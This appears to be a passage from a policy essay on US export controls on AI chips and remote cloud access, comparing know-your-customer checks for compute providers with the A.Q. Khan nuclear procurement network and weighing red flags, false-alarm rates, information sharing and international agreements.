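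The guidance does not say what share of a company makes another company its parent. Cedar clearly qualifies because it owns all of Birch. If it owned 40 per cent and five investors held the rest, the answer would depend on who controlled Birch's decisions. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries, so the operator should investigate a minority stake even if it does not lead to a licence requirement. The rule also refers to a parent *company*, which causes difficulty when the owner is an individual. If a Chinese citizen owned Birch personally, that person would be its beneficial owner, but the highest company in the chain would be in Dubai. An operator that recorded only the parent company would miss the person in control.

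### When a reseller stands between

Alder may also rent the chips to sell time on them to others. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so Alder's customers still count. But the operator knows only what Alder tells it about them. If Alder had no Chinese parent and rented 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another, the operator's records would show a single Singapore customer.

BIS's 2025 guidance suggests several measures to chip suppliers. A supplier can ask a buyer that resells to give the next customer's name and address, and can require the buyer to pass the export conditions on to its own customers. A cloud provider can attest that it is not training models for companies headquartered in China. Suppliers can also visit a data centre or send an independent auditor. A data-centre operator could put the same terms in its rental contracts. A visit is the most useful measure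 for counting machines, but to identify the people using them, an auditor would also need Alder's customer accounts, which Alder may say are confidential.

### The suspended rule on affiliates

A separate rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, would make it harder to get around the Entity List with a new subsidiary. It extended the restrictions on listed companies to unlisted businesses owned 50 per cent or more by one or more of them. The US government suspended the rule that November for a year as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027 and gives no reason.

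Until then the government generally has to list subsidiaries by name, as it did with Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. A subsidiary registered the next day would not be on the list, although the remote access rule would still apply if its ultimate parent were in China.

A shareholder in Odyssey, one of the Pakistani network's suppliers in the Emirates, managed the listed company Pegasus. His stake would not have brought Odyssey under the affiliates rule, even if the rule had been in force, because the rule covers companies owned by listed parties and he was not listed himself.

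### Objections and answers

Providers' best legal objection concerns the services they were already selling. For almost eighteen years, the official position was that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS now makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones, which fairly describes its purpose. But a provider that relied on the published opinions has good reason to complain if officials treat its past business as unlawful. The 90 days help only if BIS decides applications that quickly.

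The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 also objected that a provider does not see what its customers run, and this objection still applies. Most of the rule avoids the problem because it depends on who the customer is, but the exemption for recommender systems depends on how the customer uses the chips. An online retailer could rent 1,000 H100s to recommend products and train a general AI model on them at night, and the provider might see only that the chips were busy. The provider can ask for a written statement of use, but such statements rely on the customer's honesty. However, a customer above the threshold is renting equipment worth tens of millions of dollars, so it is reasonable to expect the provider to ask detailed questions before signing.

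Under the new rule, data-centre operators in Malaysia, who depend heavily on the Chinese market, may lose many of their customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that American chip controls on China had failed because they encouraged Chinese competitors. By the same reasoning, the rule could push Chinese companies towards data centres with Chinese chips, where Washington could not see what they were doing. Some supporters of renting argue that a provider can cut off a customer who misbehaves.

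BIS (2026) answers in its announcement that companies should not be able to get round the ban on shipping chips by renting them in a third country. This is persuasive as far as it goes, since a ban on buying has little effect on a customer who can rent the same machine abroad. Cutting off a customer is also a weaker remedy than it sounds, because a customer that has finished training a model keeps it. The question of Chinese chips is still open, since it depends on how many Chinese companies can find enough good chips at home, and the rule was less than three weeks old in early December 2026.

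Some critics will also question the motive for the rule. While officials were finishing it, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it could help the Commerce Department push back on criticism, and BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Political pressure may explain the timing, but it doesn't affect whether the threshold is right. Companies can comment on the threshold until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects it and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues.

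### Duties to identify cloud customers

The November rule makes providers investigate customers because they may need a licence. It is not a general know-your-customer rule like the one banks have. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024, under a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of American servers. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report when a foreign customer trained certain powerful AI models.

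The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not made the proposal final by mid-2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting duty. The November 2026 rule does not complete the proposal, since it amends the export regulations and the proposal belonged to a different part of the department's rules. The two also differ in which companies they cover. The proposal applied to American providers and their resellers, so it would have covered the data centre in Virginia that the November rule appears to leave out, but not an independent Singapore company like Megaspeed.

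India already imposes such a duty. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres and cloud providers to record their customers' validated names and addresses, why they hire the service, and their "ownership pattern", and to keep the records for at least five years. The order is meant to help investigate cyberattacks and sets no limit on computing power, but an Indian provider that followed it would have to ask Alder who owned it. Whether Alder named any owner beyond Birch would depend on how far the provider pressed.

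## Signs of a hidden buyer, from centrifuge parts to cloud computing

A data-centre operator will question a customer like Alder, the invented Singapore company that wanted 800 chips, only if something about the order looks wrong. In most of the purchases described so far, something looked wrong to somebody, often an employee whose job did not include asking about it. The table gives one example of each kind of sign, and its last column gives the closest equivalent that a cloud provider could check.

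| Sign | Example | Who could see it | Who acted | What a cloud provider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New firm, large order | Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips | Nvidia, server makers, lenders | Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025, after an American inquiry had begun | Ownership records and source of funds |
| Stated use does not fit | 200 spark gaps for one hospital | The broker and the manufacturer | American agents, after an anonymous tip | Scale and pattern of use, against the customer's business |
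| Changed delivery address | SCOPE's consignment of August 2002 | Managers and shipping staff | Nobody on record | Place of log-in |
| Payer is not the user | Money for Tradefin that allegedly came from Libya | Tradefin's owner and his bank | Nobody stopped the work | Payment source |
| Secrecy beyond trade custom | Tinner's habit of erasing drawings | Factory staff | Nobody; the staff accepted his explanation | A reseller that will not name its own customers |
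| Refused order reappears | Steel tubes that went to Calorstat after Zondag turned them away | Zondag, and later two Urenco employees | Zondag reported it, and the Dutch security service dropped the matter | The same owner, payer or project at another provider |

The American government has published a list of such signs, which it calls red flags, since 1996. The list, BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, includes a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business, a customer with little or no business background, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A later addition is a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. The link between Odyssey and Pegasus in the Emirates nearly fits that description.

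The list has legal weight because a seller who has seen a red flag must look into it, while one who has seen none has no duty to "go behind" what the customer says. For data centres, the law firm Morgan Lewis adds in *Global data center projects face expanding US national security scrutiny* (2026) that a customer's signed assurance is unlikely to satisfy American officials if the circumstances point to diversion.

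### What a cloud provider could look at

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that chip exporters collect more information from high-risk customers: every owner and the size of each stake, the directors and large shareholders, the intended use, and the address where the chips will run. A cloud provider could collect the same information, and it also has evidence that an exporter lacks. Egan and Heim (2023) list some of this evidence in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, including the internet addresses a customer connects from, large flows of data to or from a country of concern, and the firms to which a customer sublets the machines.

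The source of a customer's money is one of the more useful things to check, as Megaspeed shows. The company had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site relaying Bloomberg. By November 2025, it and its affiliates had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times as much. Lenders or customers must have paid for most of it, and anyone who finances chips on that scale usually has a say in who uses them. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation that works from trade and company records, concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Company registers could not establish more than that possibility, but a lender's file probably could.

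Payments can also expose a false user after an order has passed other checks. The Mayrow case, an American indictment over electronics for Iran, had not come to trial when Albright and colleagues described it. The indictment alleged that an Iranian company paid by wire transfer for tilt sensors whose declared user was a Malaysian university. Universities normally pay their own bills, so whoever received the transfer could have noticed the discrepancy. The indictment also alleged that a Dubai company paid for an order it had not placed.

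Log-in location is a weaker sign of a hidden buyer than it seems. A connection from Shenzhen to a Singapore company's account is a reason to ask questions, but a connection from Singapore or Kuala Lumpur doesn't rule out a hidden customer elsewhere. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia avoid becoming a loophole in the global AI ecosystem* (2025) described Chinese companies carrying their training data to Malaysia on hard drives and using servers there. A provider would have seen local engineers, or at least local log-ins.

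A customer's pattern of use can contradict its stated business. If a company says it only runs a finished shopping assistant but books several hundred closely connected chips for three months without a break, it is probably training a new model. Egan and Heim point out that a provider already knows the type of chip, how the machines connect and the hours used, because it needs this information for billing, so it can notice the mismatch without reading the customer's data.

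Scale is easy to measure, but checking for it finds only large users. C4ADS found Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were a small part of much larger contracts with companies that lacked the usual credentials. Fifty-six chips would fill seven ordinary AI servers, and no provider would find it unusual for a customer to rent that many.

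### Eight real alarms and two hundred false ones

All of these signs have innocent explanations. A new company with a large order may be a start-up that has just raised money. Its parent company may pay its bills, its engineers may work from three countries, and it may keep its plans secret to protect them from competitors. Honest customers far outnumber hidden ones, so even a good check will mostly flag honest customers.

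Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, 10 of whom conceal the real user. A check that catches 80 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will catch 8 of them, but it will also flag about 200 of the 9,990 honest customers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden user | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 208 | 9,792 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 208 flagged customers, about 1 in 26, are hiding anyone. If an employee needs four hours to look into each, the whole list takes 832 hours, or roughly five months of one person's work, and the provider ends up apologizing to nearly every customer it investigates. Someone who has closed fifty innocent files in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. The provider could instead refuse everyone on the list, but it would lose 200 honest customers to get rid of 8.

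Those figures are invented for the example. Nobody knows how many cloud customers conceal a user, or how often a given check would catch them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of customer checks as "medium", meaning that a sophisticated buyer could evade them, and they say they based their ratings on judgement rather than tests. A real catch rate would also fall over time, because people who want to hide can read the published red flags. When Humayun Khan learned that spark gaps needed a statement of use, he offered to provide one within five days.

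A second check helps if it measures something different. Suppose the provider examines the payments of the 208 flagged customers, and this check also catches 80 per cent of hidden users and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. About 6 hidden users and 4 honest customers would remain, few enough to investigate properly. But the two checks together would miss about 4 of the 10 hidden users, up from 2 with the first check alone.

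The improvement depends on the two checks being independent, but honest customers often fail both for the same reason. The start-up that looked suspicious because it was new will look suspicious again because an investor pays its bills. If a fifth of the honest customers who failed the first check also failed the payment check, 40 of them would remain alongside the 6.

A provider can gain as much by checking fewer customers as by improving the check. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 customers rent enough chips to matter, and 5 of those 100 are hiding someone. Running the original check on only those 100 would produce 4 true alarms and about 2 false ones. This is a good argument for a high threshold like the one in the American rule, although the provider would then not look for hidden users among its smaller customers.

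The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the provider follows up. A good question is one that an honest customer can answer quickly and a front company cannot. The IAEA set a similar test when it required an Iraqi hospital to return each used trigger. A cloud provider might ask to see the contract between the customer and whoever is paying, or to talk to the engineers who will use the machines.

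### What providers could learn from one another

Some signs of a hidden buyer do not appear in any single seller's records. Mayrow and its three sister companies in Dubai divided their orders among suppliers in several American states, which Albright and colleagues think made each company less conspicuous. A supplier in Florida saw a small trading company that wanted filters, and one in California saw another that wanted microprocessors. Comparing addresses would have connected the two companies. One supplier did have a clue, since Majidco allegedly told it that the company had changed its name to Micatic, but the supplier heard no explanation for the change.

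Rented computing has the same weakness. A company that rents 300 chips from each of three providers uses 900, but each provider sees a medium-sized customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a provider's records cover only its own machines, so a customer one provider turns away can divide its work among others or move to another country. The American threshold counts what customers use in one data centre or a linked group, so somebody else would have to add up the total across unrelated operators.

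Banks faced this problem decades ago, when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day and some customers responded by splitting their deposits across several accounts or days. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information, as financial institutions already do to spot patterns of fraud across separate networks. Egan and Heim made a similar proposal in 2023. Neither paper measures how many hidden customers this would catch.

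How much pooling could help depends on what the providers share. Suppose the first provider investigates its 208 alarms, confirms the 8 hidden users and refuses them. All 8 then apply to another provider, 4 of them under new company names. If the first provider has shared its refusals, the second will recognise 4 immediately, with hardly any false alarms, and should catch about 3 of the other 4 by its own methods. Without the shared list, it would catch about 6 of the 8, and only by investigating 200 more innocent customers.

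If the first provider had shared its raw alarms instead, every provider would treat two hundred honest companies as suspects, and few of those companies would ever learn why. Any pooling scheme therefore needs to share only refusals that followed a proper inquiry, give the reason for each, and let companies correct mistakes. It also needs to record owners, payers and addresses along with company names, or a refused customer could get around it by registering a new company.

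Pooling customer information exposes commercial secrets. A rival that sees a provider's customer list knows whom to approach with a lower price, and the size of an order can reveal that an AI developer is about to train a large model. Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. They are somewhat reassured by an official statement that companies may share information on cyberattacks without breaking the law, and they want similar guidance for computing.

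One technical remedy is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. A provider could learn that a rival had refused an owner without learning anything about the rival's other customers. But if one provider recorded the owner as Birch and the other had traced the ownership as far as Cedar, the method would find no match.

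Identity checks also intrude on privacy, because even a check on a company asks for the names, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its owners and managers. In *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, the law firm Crowell & Moring advised cloud companies facing the 2024 American proposal that they should work out whether they could collect and keep such data about foreigners securely. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an American policy institute's finding that identity checks for cloud customers conflict with other rules, including those on privacy. The conflict is real, but privacy law has not prevented banks from making the same checks, though it has made them expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022. Cloud providers would spend far less if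 they checked only customers who rent hundreds of chips.

### Proposals for counting chips and computing work

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten checks, and the three they rate most effective all establish where a chip is. One is a physical inspection. Another times a chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known place, because a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second cannot be on another continent. In the third, officials would pick a serial number at random and give the owner a day or two to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. This resembles the IAEA's rule for the Iraqi hospital. Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden to be small, since one large computing centre already replaced about nine chips a year for every 2,000 it ran.

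Even an inspection can miss a diversion. American prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Supermicro set out dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers in place of machines that had gone to China, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors were there. No court has ruled on the allegations. Inspectors can guard against such deception by switching on the machines and checking visitors' names beforehand.

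None of these three methods would identify a renter. A chip can be exactly where its owner said and answer every signal on time while a company that could not have bought it rents it all year. The checks on users received lower ratings. Comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business would have caught the order for 200 spark gaps, but this check was rated "low" because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a front company in the right trade.

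Avellar and Grunewald also propose audits of the computing work that a provider sells to each customer. The provider would multiply a chip's top speed by the share of that speed in use, the running time in seconds and the number of chips. For 800 H100s that run for 30 days at 60 per cent of their top speed, the result is:

989.5 trillion × 0.6 × 2,592,000 × 800 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Four hundred chips would do the same work in 60 days. An audit would find that both customers used the same total amount of computing, although only the first would cross the American threshold. Auditors could compare the result with the customer's bills, which a provider has little reason to understate. The paper acknowledges that the government has no system for accrediting auditors, and that the most worrying projects may not need unusually large amounts of computing.

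Customer checks are an older idea. Egan and Heim based theirs on banking rules and aimed them at the companies training the most powerful models. A provider would add up each customer's use and pay attention when it reached 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold. They expected few borderline cases because most customers would use either very little or an enormous amount. They also opposed a general ban on Chinese customers, preferring to see who was using the chips before deciding whom to refuse. The November rule instead requires a licence based on where the customer's parent has its headquarters. In practice the two approaches complement each other. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that without some form of customer check the United States cannot enforce its existing controls or know how companies get round them.

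### Where rented computing differs from centrifuge parts

The people checking AI customers have some advantages over the officials who dealt with Khan. A provider can switch off a customer's access in the middle of a project, whereas a centrifuge casing was out of officials' control once it left Dubai. Khan also had many suppliers to choose from, while a buyer whom Nvidia refuses cannot easily find another supplier.

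Computing providers also keep better records than most of Khan's suppliers did. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes what large American platforms already log about customers who use their hosted AI models, including who made a request and, in some cases, its content. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google keeps its own for 90. Those periods are long enough to look for recent misuse but too short for a case like SCOPE, whose business with Tahir ran for almost two years before the police heard of it. Billing records last longer, but they only show how much a customer used. India's requirement to keep customer records for five years is closer to what investigating a procurement network would require.

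Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then go on sale in China, so Epoch AI can estimate the number of smuggled chips independently from evidence at each stage. Rented computing time doesn't pass through a market in the customer's country. If the provider's log is false, there is no second record to compare it with, except perhaps the customer's payments.

What a cloud customer orders also reveals less about its purpose. British officials recognised Pakistan's inverters because the specification suited only centrifuges, but every customer for an H100 gets the same H100. Harmful work may not stand out by its volume either. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* doubts, for instance, that a provider could reliably use the amount of computing to identify a customer searching for software flaws.

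Refusing only some orders also does less to stop a computing customer than a centrifuge buyer. Without the spinning cylinders, Libya could not build a single new machine from its other parts. Computing has no equivalent part, so a customer denied half the chips it wanted can train a smaller model or take longer. Catching 80 per cent of the orders for centrifuge parts might stop the plant, but a customer denied 80 per cent of the computing it asked for can still use the remaining fifth.

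### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Several writers think that nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. Afina and Lewis's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) was an early objection to an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a commentary in an online magazine, gives three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Governments cannot withhold any ingredient of AI as they can enriched uranium or plutonium. A country either has the bomb or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

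The argument about ingredients is strong against an IAEA for AI, because IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material and nobody can account for software that way. It is weaker against a comparison with Khan's suppliers, who sold tubes, pumps, lathes and power supplies rather than uranium. That equipment had many ordinary uses and came from companies that mostly wanted the business, so the trade in it has more in common with a trade in chips. The commentary also cites the smuggling of Nvidia chips as evidence that governments cannot withhold them. By that standard, governments could not withhold centrifuges either, yet delay still had some value.

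The objection about civil and military uses is harder to answer. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that bombs and large AI models both depend on scarce physical inputs, but argues that AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by historians at RWTH Aachen, replies that the nuclear line was never so sharp. Governments argued over where it lay in most proliferation crises, and settled on the instruments they could agree on.

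The two sides in a nuclear dispute, such as the one over Iran's enrichment programme, can measure the same thing even when they disagree about the politics. An inspector can test a uranium sample to find out whether its enrichment suits a reactor or a bomb. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. The nuclear suppliers needed two decades to agree on their lists, and governments have no agreed list of dangerous uses of AI to start from.

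Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* raises a different doubt, about how much credit the nuclear controls deserve. Only nine states have the bomb, mainly because nearly all the others decided against it after weighing the drawbacks, so export controls never had to stop a hundred determined buyers. Very few large companies have decided against having computing power, so customer checks on AI would face much more demand than the nuclear controls did.

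Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and concluded that the comparison can still be useful despite the differences. Some of the most valuable lessons concern what failed, or what would fail if governments copied it. Hatz sorts the literature into work on the early governance of new technologies, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Smuggling networks have no category of their own, although the practical resemblance seems closest there.

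### What states would have to agree on

Governments that want common customer checks can learn from two existing groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with agreement on which goods were dangerous. FATF, the money-laundering body, tells its members to make banks identify their customers, and publishes a list of places that fail to do so. Egan and Heim recommend a body like FATF for computing. Identifying customers looks like the easier place to start, because Singapore and Malaysia could require it of data centres without agreeing with Washington on which customers to refuse. A shared ban could begin with weapons of mass destruction, which the Security Council already requires every state to act against.

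Buyers can get around such an agreement through its least careful member. After the Emirates closed Mayrow, the orders moved to Malaysia, where the network already had a partner. AI chips have also taken several routes. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. A hub for renting out computing power doesn't need a port or a place on a trade route, since customers can reach it from anywhere. But it needs thousands of advanced chips, which are much harder to acquire unnoticed than a licence to trade in a free zone. Washington can therefore put pressure on a careless country by slowing its supply of chips, which nobody could do to Dubai when Khan's network operated there.

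Membership should not count as proof that a country's checks work, as Turkey and South Africa showed in the nuclear trade. Banking had a similar problem. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for more than a decade after 1972, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A country on the list of reliable members should be able to show that it has penalised someone for breaking the rules.

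Members would also have to tell one another about refusals, as the nuclear suppliers do, and about large approvals, which the suppliers did not share in Khan's time. Otherwise a customer could collect a little computing power from each country without anyone noticing.

Sharing refusals achieves little if another member is free to take the order. The nuclear suppliers only have to consult the member that refused before taking it. For computing, a ban on accepting refused customers would be better, because a customer can move its work to another provider in a day, long before two governments have finished consulting. The ban would need safeguards, or a government could use it to keep business away from a foreign competitor. Each refusal should come with evidence and lapse after a fixed time unless the country that issued it renews it.

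Countries that host data centres would want something in return, and Hatz describes two 2024 proposals that try to provide it. Under "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, members would regulate their most powerful AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies of chips and other essential inputs to countries outside the group. "NPT+" would adapt the Non-Proliferation Treaty to allow limited access to advanced AI, with rules on its use and a way to share the gains. A 2026 CFR podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, also raised the treaty as a possible model. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a trial run for such agreements, since both need reliable ways to find out where chips are and who uses them.

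The obstacle is that the present checks are aimed mainly at China. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could raise the same objection to a scheme in which the United States decides who may rent chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later, when both powers had large arsenals and a common interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A customer check that China might accept would have to protect China too, for instance by helping it detect terrorist groups or criminal gangs renting computing power under a respectable company's name.
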